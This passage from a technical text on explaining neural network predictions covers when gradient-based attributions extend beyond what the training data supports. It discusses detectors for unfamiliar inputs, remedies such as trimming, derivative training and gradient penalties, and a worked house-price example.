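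Networks' explanations can agree for reasons other than the data. Choi and Farnia took weights already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on separate halves of a smaller dataset, and pairs of the resulting networks produced almost identical heat maps. They attribute this to the additional data, but the shared starting weights could also have contributed, since training leaves some components of the weights unchanged. Smoothing, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, can also increase agreement. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compares networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet and reports that smoothing makes explanations more stable but less faithful to the network. Smoothed attributions can therefore pass a check for agreement even if the underlying gradients disagree.

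### Checking the inputs that an explanation method uses

Integrated gradients and perturbation methods evaluate the network at many artificial inputs, so checking only the explained input is not enough. The user can collect all m inputs z₁, …, z_m that the method evaluates, run a distance or density check on each, and calculate

outside share = (number of zⱼ that the check flags) / m

Any threshold will also flag some real inputs, so the share of the method's inputs that are flagged needs to be compared with the share for held-out real examples. If the check flags 5 per cent of those examples and 60 per cent of the method's inputs, most of the explanation depends on artificial cases that do not resemble the data.

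Networks C and D were trained on data in which both features were between 2 and 4. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (3, 3) with 50 steps evaluates 33 points outside that range, or 66 per cent. Shapley values with zeros as replacements use four inputs, of which three, or 75 per cent, are outside it. With a baseline of (2, 2), integrated gradients evaluates no points outside the range.

For integrated gradients, it helps to weight each point by its contribution to the score. In network D, the part of the path outside the data contributes −4 to the attribution of x₁ and the part inside contributes 1. The outside part therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the total absolute contribution, compared with 67 per cent in network C.

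A range check can miss SHAP's unrealistic inputs, because SHAP combines feature values from different real applicants, and each value is ordinary on its own. An auditor can instead train a classifier to distinguish the explanation method's inputs from real examples, as Slack and colleagues did to deceive LIME and SHAP. If the classifier is right far more than half the time on balanced, held-out samples, the method is using unrealistic inputs.

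A low outside share does not rule out off-manifold slopes. Integrated gradients has an outside share of zero on the bank's manipulated model, even though it gives income and taxes huge scores.

### Using abnormal attributions as a warning

The attributions themselves may show that an input is unfamiliar. In *GAIA* (2023), Chen, Li and colleagues noticed that attribution heat maps looked messy for photographs unlike the training images. They used this to develop two detection scores that require neither retraining nor access to the training data.

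Both scores use gradients with respect to a convolutional network's hidden layers rather than its pixels. Each layer produces several grids of numbers, called channels. The first score, GAIA-Z, calculates the share of positions in each channel where the gradient of the predicted class's score is not zero:

ε = (number of positions with a nonzero gradient) / (number of positions in the channel)

Many of these gradients are exactly zero for familiar images, but far fewer are for unfamiliar ones. GAIA-Z squares the shares, sums them over all channels and layers, and takes the square root. The second score, GAIA-A, instead divides the size of the average gradient in each channel by the square root of a similar average for the last layer.

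The tests mainly measured the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z wrongly accepted an average of 3.3 per cent across five sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 26.4 per cent for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 29.1 and 74.5 per cent. The supplement to *GAIA* reports that these figures varied by about 1.4 and 3.4 percentage points across five networks trained with different random seeds. It also reports that the method takes 0.52 milliseconds per CIFAR image in large batches, so it needs far less computation than training an ensemble.

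GAIA did worse on ImageNet. GAIA-A wrongly accepted 37.4 per cent and GAIA-Z 52.9 per cent, compared with 32.2 and 36.8 per cent for two earlier methods. Chen, Li and colleagues also report that GAIA performed worse on transformers.

Newer detectors usually report results on OpenOOD, a shared benchmark that separates clearly different images from similar ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a cheaper relative of the ensemble check. It samples many slightly different sets of weights around the trained ones and measures how much the network's output changes. The table gives AUROC in per cent:

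| Detector | CIFAR-10, different images | CIFAR-10, similar images | CIFAR-100, different images | CIFAR-100, similar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-Z (Chen, Li and colleagues) | 99.4 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 89.2 |
| Hidden-layer boxes (Yahiaoui and colleagues) | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| Sampled weights (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*) | 93.9 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 76.9 |

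These figures do not show that GAIA is better, because the test images differ. GAIA was tested on only one set of images similar to the training data, crops from Tiny ImageNet, while OpenOOD also uses CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set for CIFAR-10 and vice versa. The choice of network also matters, since GAIA-Z's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was only 73.4 per cent with a different network trained on CIFAR-100.

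All three detectors do worse on images similar to the training data, and *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of detectors that work on an already trained classifier. Inputs near the edge of the training data are usually similar to it, so detectors are weakest where slopes first become unreliable. The published scores for these images may also be too high. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns that some tests label a class as unfamiliar even though the network was trained on it.

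GAIA provides evidence that gradients change on unfamiliar images, but its experiments measure how well it detects those images, not whether their attributions are wrong. The model can also have a slope that the data does not support at an input whose hidden-layer gradients look normal.

### When distance and agreement mislead

Rocha and colleagues argue that neither distance nor disagreement can reliably show which questions can be answered from the training data. Their main experiment used the function sin(x² + y²), whose value depends only on the distance r from the origin. The 1,200 training points came from a quarter of a ring with r between 1 and 2.2, and the test queries had r between 2.2 and 4.

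The function repeats whenever u = r² increases by 2π, or about 6.28. Training covers values of u from 1 to 4.84. A query further out has an answer in the training data if subtracting a multiple of 2π brings its u into that interval. This happens for u between 7.28 and 11.12 and again from 13.57 to the end of the test region at 16. These bands cover 6.27 of the test region's 11.16 units of u, or 56.2 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of the sampled queries fell within them.

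A search over mathematical formulas recovered sin(x² + y²) from the training points and answered one group of queries almost perfectly. An ensemble of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on that group and 4.21 on the rest, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. The networks were also overconfident, because they disagreed with each other by only about a quarter of their error. A distance check wrongly rated the queries that the formula could answer as more uncertain, because they were on average 1.16 units from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the others.

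The figure of 56.3 per cent depends on the chosen ranges, and would have been zero if the queries had stopped at r = 2.69. The experiment also covers only one noise-free function, with a simple formula that the search could express. Most importantly, the ensemble was badly wrong on both groups, so a user who wanted to explain one of its neural networks would have been right to heed the distance warnings. They were false alarms only for someone who had the exact formula.

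A second experiment by Rocha and colleagues, on the function 1/r², comes closer to a real false alarm. An ensemble of networks that received r directly had an error of 0.046 at angles absent from training, about the same as at familiar angles. A distance check on x and y could flag these inputs, even though the networks' design makes both their outputs and their slopes carry over from one angle to another.

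The same experiment is also the strongest evidence against relying on agreement between networks. When r was larger than in training, an ensemble of ordinary ReLU networks had an error of 2.42, but the disagreement between the networks was only 9 per cent of that error. All the networks extended their predictions in a straight line in the same direction, so they agreed on a wrong answer. Rocha and colleagues measured predictions rather than attributions, but networks that extend the same line also have the same slope, so attributions based on that slope would agree too.

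Li and colleagues raise another objection to ensembles. They refitted only the last layer of an image classifier and found that, as the training data grew, uncertainty about that layer's weights shrank and unfamiliar images became harder to detect. Their goal was to recognise inputs from a different distribution. Disagreement between networks that fit the data equally well is closer to what someone checking an explanation needs to measure. However, the refitted networks have few ways to disagree because they share all the earlier layers. An ensemble is a stronger test if its members also differ in design, like the ReLU and sigmoid networks in the parabola example.

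## How to keep explanations within the data

When the training data does not support a slope, a user can leave that slope out of the explanation, train the network on data that extends beyond the inputs that need explaining, or build knowledge about the slope into training. These remedies change which inputs the explanation covers or how the network learns, while tangent-space projection and in-data baselines, described earlier, change only the explanation method.

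### Leaving out the edge

The simplest remedy is to explain only inputs some distance inside the training range. *Interpretable Models in ANNs* (Li, 2020) used this remedy to turn a ReLU network into a readable formula. Li trained a network on the data, calculated its slope at many points, trained a second network on those slopes, and repeated the process for higher derivatives. Li then used the derivatives at a few points to find the coefficients of a polynomial.

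Errors in the slopes pass from each network to the next. Li found that predictions were less accurate near the boundary of the training data, so he sampled the slopes from a smaller area than the previous training set covered. From examples of 0.5x² − 2x + 1 with x between 1 and 26, the method recovered 0.51x² − 2.25x + 2.2. Li doesn't report how much smaller the area was or compare the result with sampling from the full area, so the experiment doesn't show how much the change helped.

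The right width for the margin depends on how far the effect of the edge reaches into the data. For the natural spline fitted to x² earlier, the slope error two examples in from the end was 7 per cent of the error at the end, so a margin of two examples removes most of the error. The quadratic fitted by least squares needs a much wider margin. To halve the largest standard deviation of its slope, a user would have to ignore everything outside the middle 45 per cent of the range. For a network, the user can choose the width more directly by retraining it and widening the margin until the retrained networks' attributions agree about as well at the margin's inner border as in the middle of the data.

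With many features, most inputs lie near the edge of at least one feature's range, as the cube calculation earlier showed, so withholding every explanation within a margin of an edge would exclude most inputs. It is better to withhold only the extreme feature's score. The other scores still need checking, because few training examples may share the extreme value.

Trimming also removes the cases that people may most want explained, such as the sickest patients or the applicants with the lowest incomes. Users can sometimes ask a less precise question about these cases. For example, the data may determine fairly well how the prediction differs between incomes of 250,000 and 390,000 dollars, even if it doesn't determine the effect of one more dollar at 390,000, because the difference depends on two outputs instead of the slope at one point.

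Trimming is common in statistics but not always necessary. In *Multivariate local polynomial estimators*, Fan and Guerre (2016) proved that local polynomial regression with several features has good bias and variance properties near the boundary, and concluded that trimming is not needed there. They assume that examples continue to appear close to the boundary as the sample grows. Their result concerns how fast the error in the fitted function shrinks, so errors near the boundary can still be several times larger than in the interior, as Sidorenko and Riedel found. The result also does not automatically apply to networks, which do not fit a separate polynomial around each input.

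### Training on a wider range

If more data is available, the edge can be moved outwards instead. Mulle and colleagues tested this on the formula a(1/b − 1), whose largest errors lay along the boundary. They trained each model on a million examples, with both inputs drawn from the stated training range, and measured its errors only on the range of interest:

| Range of interest | Training range | Typical error (root-mean-square) | Largest error |
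|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 4.9 | 1.1 to 4.9 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 to 4.9 | 1 to 5 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.06 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.28 × 10⁻⁷ |

A small expansion reduced the typical error by a factor of 6 and the largest error by a factor of 44. It left a margin of 2.5 per cent of the training range at each end, which suggests that a narrow margin can be enough when data is plentiful and free of noise.

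The larger expansion made the typical error 145 times as large. Mulle and colleagues attribute this to thinner data, since only a quarter of the million examples fell in the range of interest. They warn against expanding the range far without adding examples in proportion. The wider range also made the task harder, because 1/b curves eight times as sharply at b = 1 as at b = 2.

The largest error was about 560 times the typical error without the larger expansion and 5 times with it. This suggests that expansion removed isolated peaks in the error, even though it made the model less accurate overall. Narrow peaks produce large errors in slope, so the slopes near the edge may also have improved, but the experiment measured only outputs, not slopes.

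When feature ranges widen, keeping the data equally dense requires more examples, and the increase grows with the number of features. The small expansion widened each range by about 5 per cent, which would require 11 per cent more examples with two features and 13 times as many with 50.

Engineers can often collect the extra data, for instance by testing a material at temperatures outside the range expected in use. This is easier with a simulator, which lets them add examples where the model's errors are greatest. For their power-grid model, Mulle and colleagues generated about 2 million more examples from the unsettled first seconds of the simulations, which cut the largest error in generator speed by 51 per cent. Some data cannot be collected, however. If the law sets a tax rate at 40 per cent, a lender cannot collect data on applicants who pay 30 per cent.

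When new data is unavailable, training can focus on the existing examples with the largest errors. Mulle and colleagues sampled such examples more often, which reduced both the typical and the largest errors for four of their five formulas. They also trained a small "patching" network to correct the model around its worst error. For the formula a(1/b − 1), this reduced the largest error by 93 per cent on the points used to fit the patch, but by only 11 per cent on new points.

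These methods can improve the fit near the edge, but they add no examples beyond it. Patching applies its correction only inside a fixed neighbourhood, so the output can jump at the border, leaving the gradient undefined there. If neither sampling nor patching gives stable attributions, the remaining options are to leave a margin or to supply knowledge from outside the data.

### Training on known slopes

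Sometimes the correct slopes are known, for example because a simulator calculates them along with its outputs. Training can then penalise errors in the slope directly. With one feature, the loss for an example with output y and slope y′ is

(f(x) − y)² + c²(f′(x) − y′)²

where c sets the weight of the slope. An example at the edge then constrains the slope there without needing a neighbour on the other side. With several features, known partial derivatives also constrain off-manifold directions.

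Avrutskiy (2017), in *Enhancing approximation abilities of neural networks by training derivatives*, tested this idea with derivatives up to the fifth order. On a smooth function of two inputs, a network trained only on outputs had a typical error of 0.23 per cent of the function's standard deviation. A network that also learned from derivatives reached 0.0002 per cent with the same amount of computation, about 1,000 times lower. On a second task, involving points on a spiral, the improvement was 140-fold. Both tasks were noise-free. The errors are averages over the whole test region, so they do not show how much accuracy improved near the edge.

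Training can use a known differential equation instead of known slopes. It puts the network's derivatives into the equation and reduces the difference between the two sides. When Avrutskiy solved such an equation on a disc, also penalising the derivatives of this difference made the solution 13 times more accurate with about an eighth as many points. The training points do not need measured outputs, so the same approach can constrain a network beyond its measurements, provided that the equation still holds there.

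### Monotonicity and functional forms

Experts often know the direction of an effect but not its size. A monotonicity constraint forces the output never to fall, or never to rise, as a feature increases. A ReLU network can meet the first kind of constraint by keeping the feature's first-layer weights and all later weights non-negative. In the earlier example of five networks that scored an applicant with the highest income in the data, the income slopes ranged from −0.40 to 0.30. The constraint would rule out the two negative slopes, but it would not show which of the positive ones is right. Agreement between the networks would also no longer be evidence about the sign, because the constraint forces them to agree on it.

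In a ReLU network constrained to non-negative weights, the slope can never decrease as the feature increases, so the network can't follow a relationship with diminishing returns. Its slope is largest at the upper edge of the data, where the true slope is smallest. Other designs avoid this, for example by including units that level off.

A functional form determines how the slope varies across the whole range of an input. If a model predicts spending as β log(income) plus other terms, the slope for income is β/income everywhere. All the examples help to estimate β, so the slope at the highest income has the same relative uncertainty as the slope in the middle. But if the form is wrong, the model gives a precise but incorrect slope.

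Li illustrates the danger with the rule that velocities add, v = v₁ + v₂. The theory of relativity gives

v = (v₁ + v₂) / (1 + v₁v₂/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 300 metres per second each, the two formulas differ by one part in a trillion, so no ordinary measurement could tell them apart. At half the speed of light each, simple addition gives c instead of 0.8c, an error of 25 per cent. Its slope with respect to v₁ is 1 instead of 0.48, which is more than twice the correct value.

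### Penalties on the gradient

A gradient penalty requires no problem-specific knowledge. It pushes training toward flatter functions by adding λ‖∇f(x)‖² to the loss, where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of the input gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A linear model shows what this does to an explanation. Suppose that the true slope along some direction is b and that the training data has variance v in that direction. With a squared-error loss, the fitted slope is

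w = b × v / (v + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the slope is 9 per cent too low in a direction with variance 1 and 91 per cent too low in a direction with variance 0.01. In a direction where the data never varies, the slope is zero. As with weight decay, retraining would give the same slopes even where they are wrong.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) makes a related argument for networks. It splits the penalty into one part for the slope along the data manifold and another for the slope off it. Shrinking the slope along the manifold makes predictions worse, which limits how far training can shrink it. Shrinking the off-manifold slope doesn't reduce accuracy on the data, so that slope should shrink first.

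They tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding noise along and off an estimated manifold and measuring the change in the network's output. With little regularisation, noise off the manifold changed the output more than noise along it. As they strengthened the regularisation penalty, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. With a still stronger penalty, both sensitivities fell and accuracy dropped steeply. Randomised smoothing, which averages the network's output over noisy inputs, and adversarial training gave the same pattern.

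The intermediate networks' gradients were also the most similar to those of a separate generative model of the images. Srinivas and colleagues used that model as a stand-in for the ideal classifier, whose gradients are unknown. They point out that the data does not define even the ideal classifier off the manifold. A zero slope there is therefore a sensible convention, but the data does not require it.

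### Adversarial training

Adversarial training slightly changes each training input in the way that most increases the loss, and trains the network to still give the original answer. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether this makes input gradients better explanations. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked ones, and trained new networks on each. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

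For standard ResNets, a common type of image classifier, the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy than the top-ranked ones on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet when the datasets kept less than 40 per cent of the pixels. For simpler standard networks, the top-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy on house numbers, as expected, but the ranking was mostly no better than a random one on clothing images. For adversarially trained networks, the top-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy on all four datasets.

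A second experiment used images with a handwritten digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, with the positions chosen at random. Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both halves, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

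When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top half of the image, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They concluded that a gradient can highlight features that matter in other images, and called this feature leakage. Feature leakage resembles the effect of curved manifolds described earlier.

These results may not carry over to tabular regression, because regression models have no borders between classes. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) traces part of the benefit to those borders. In adversarially trained networks, the gradient is closer to perpendicular to the nearest border.

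Adversarial training also assumes that a small change to the input leaves the correct answer the same. This is reasonable when classifying photographs, but not when the answer varies continuously with the input. If the true slope for income is 2, changing income by 0.1 changes the correct answer by 0.2, and training the network to ignore that change pushes its slope towards zero. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for data other than images.

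### Stability without correctness

An explanation can become more stable by one measure and less stable by another. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training concentrated attributions on fewer pixels and made them change less when the researchers added noise to the image, but also made them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. On clothing images, the score for this instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for the plain gradient, and smoothing an early layer of the network lowered it to 11.8. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

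Comparing attributions with outputs matters because an explanation should change when the prediction does. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing stability measures for largely ignoring the change in output.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) reports that stabilising explanations with explicit penalties on curvature made training about four times slower. It proposes a larger learning rate as an alternative that takes little extra compute, since this tends to lead training to functions that curve less. Such a function has a more stable gradient, but it will still have the wrong slope if the true relationship bends sharply near the edge of the training data. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes more generally that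 methods for stabilising explanations do not guarantee that the model uses the right features.

### A worked case: the price of a large house

Suppose an estate agent uses a ReLU network to estimate house prices. The network was trained on 4,000 sales, with floor areas from 40 to 400 square metres. For a 20-year-old house with 380 square metres and 11 rooms, it predicts 900,000 euros. Gradient × input gives floor area a score of −190,000 euros, as though the house would be worth more if it were smaller.

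The analyst first checks the calculation by raising the floor area from 380 to 381 square metres. The prediction falls by 500 euros, and 380 × −500 is −190,000, so the score is faithful to the network.

The data gives this explanation little support. The house is inside the training range, but only four smaller houses and one larger one are within 20 square metres of its floor area. Floor area and number of rooms also have a correlation of 0.9, which gives a variance inflation factor of 5.3, so few sales show the effect of extra floor area without extra rooms. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would not solve the problem, because its path would start from a house with no floor area.

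The analyst then trains four more networks with new seeds and resampled data. For each network, the analyst also compares the house with one of 250 square metres and 8 rooms that is otherwise identical. This changes floor area and rooms together, as they change in the data, and about 60 sales resemble the smaller house. All figures are in thousands of euros:

| Network | Prediction | Score for floor area | Score for age | Difference from the smaller house |
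|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in use) | 900 | −190 | −38 | 210 |
| 2 | 912 | 342 | −42 | 228 |
| 3 | 905 | 608 | −40 | 219 |
| 4 | 893 | 76 | −44 | 205 |
| 5 | 898 | −114 | −36 | 213 |

The predictions differ by about 2 per cent, but the scores for floor area differ even in sign. A monotonicity constraint would rule out the two negative scores but would not settle the choice between 76,000 and 608,000 euros. The scores for age are all close to −40,000, and the differences from the smaller house are all close to 215,000.

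Networks of the same design can agree on a wrong answer, so the analyst also trains two networks with tanh units. These estimate the difference from the smaller house at 207,000 and 221,000 euros and give similar scores for age. That supports both results, but all seven networks rely on the same five sales of similarly large houses. Those houses sold for between 780,000 and 1,010,000 euros, so the true difference is much less certain than the networks' agreement suggests.

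The analyst tells the owner that the house's age lowers the estimate by about 40,000 euros and that its size adds roughly 200,000 euros compared with the smaller house, though the size comparison is based on very few similar sales. The analyst withholds the score for floor area, −500 euros per square metre, whose sign changes when the network is retrained. If the owner asks what a small extension would add, the analyst has to answer that the model cannot reliably estimate it. An auditor who asks how the network in use behaves should still receive the floor-area score, with a note about the sign change.
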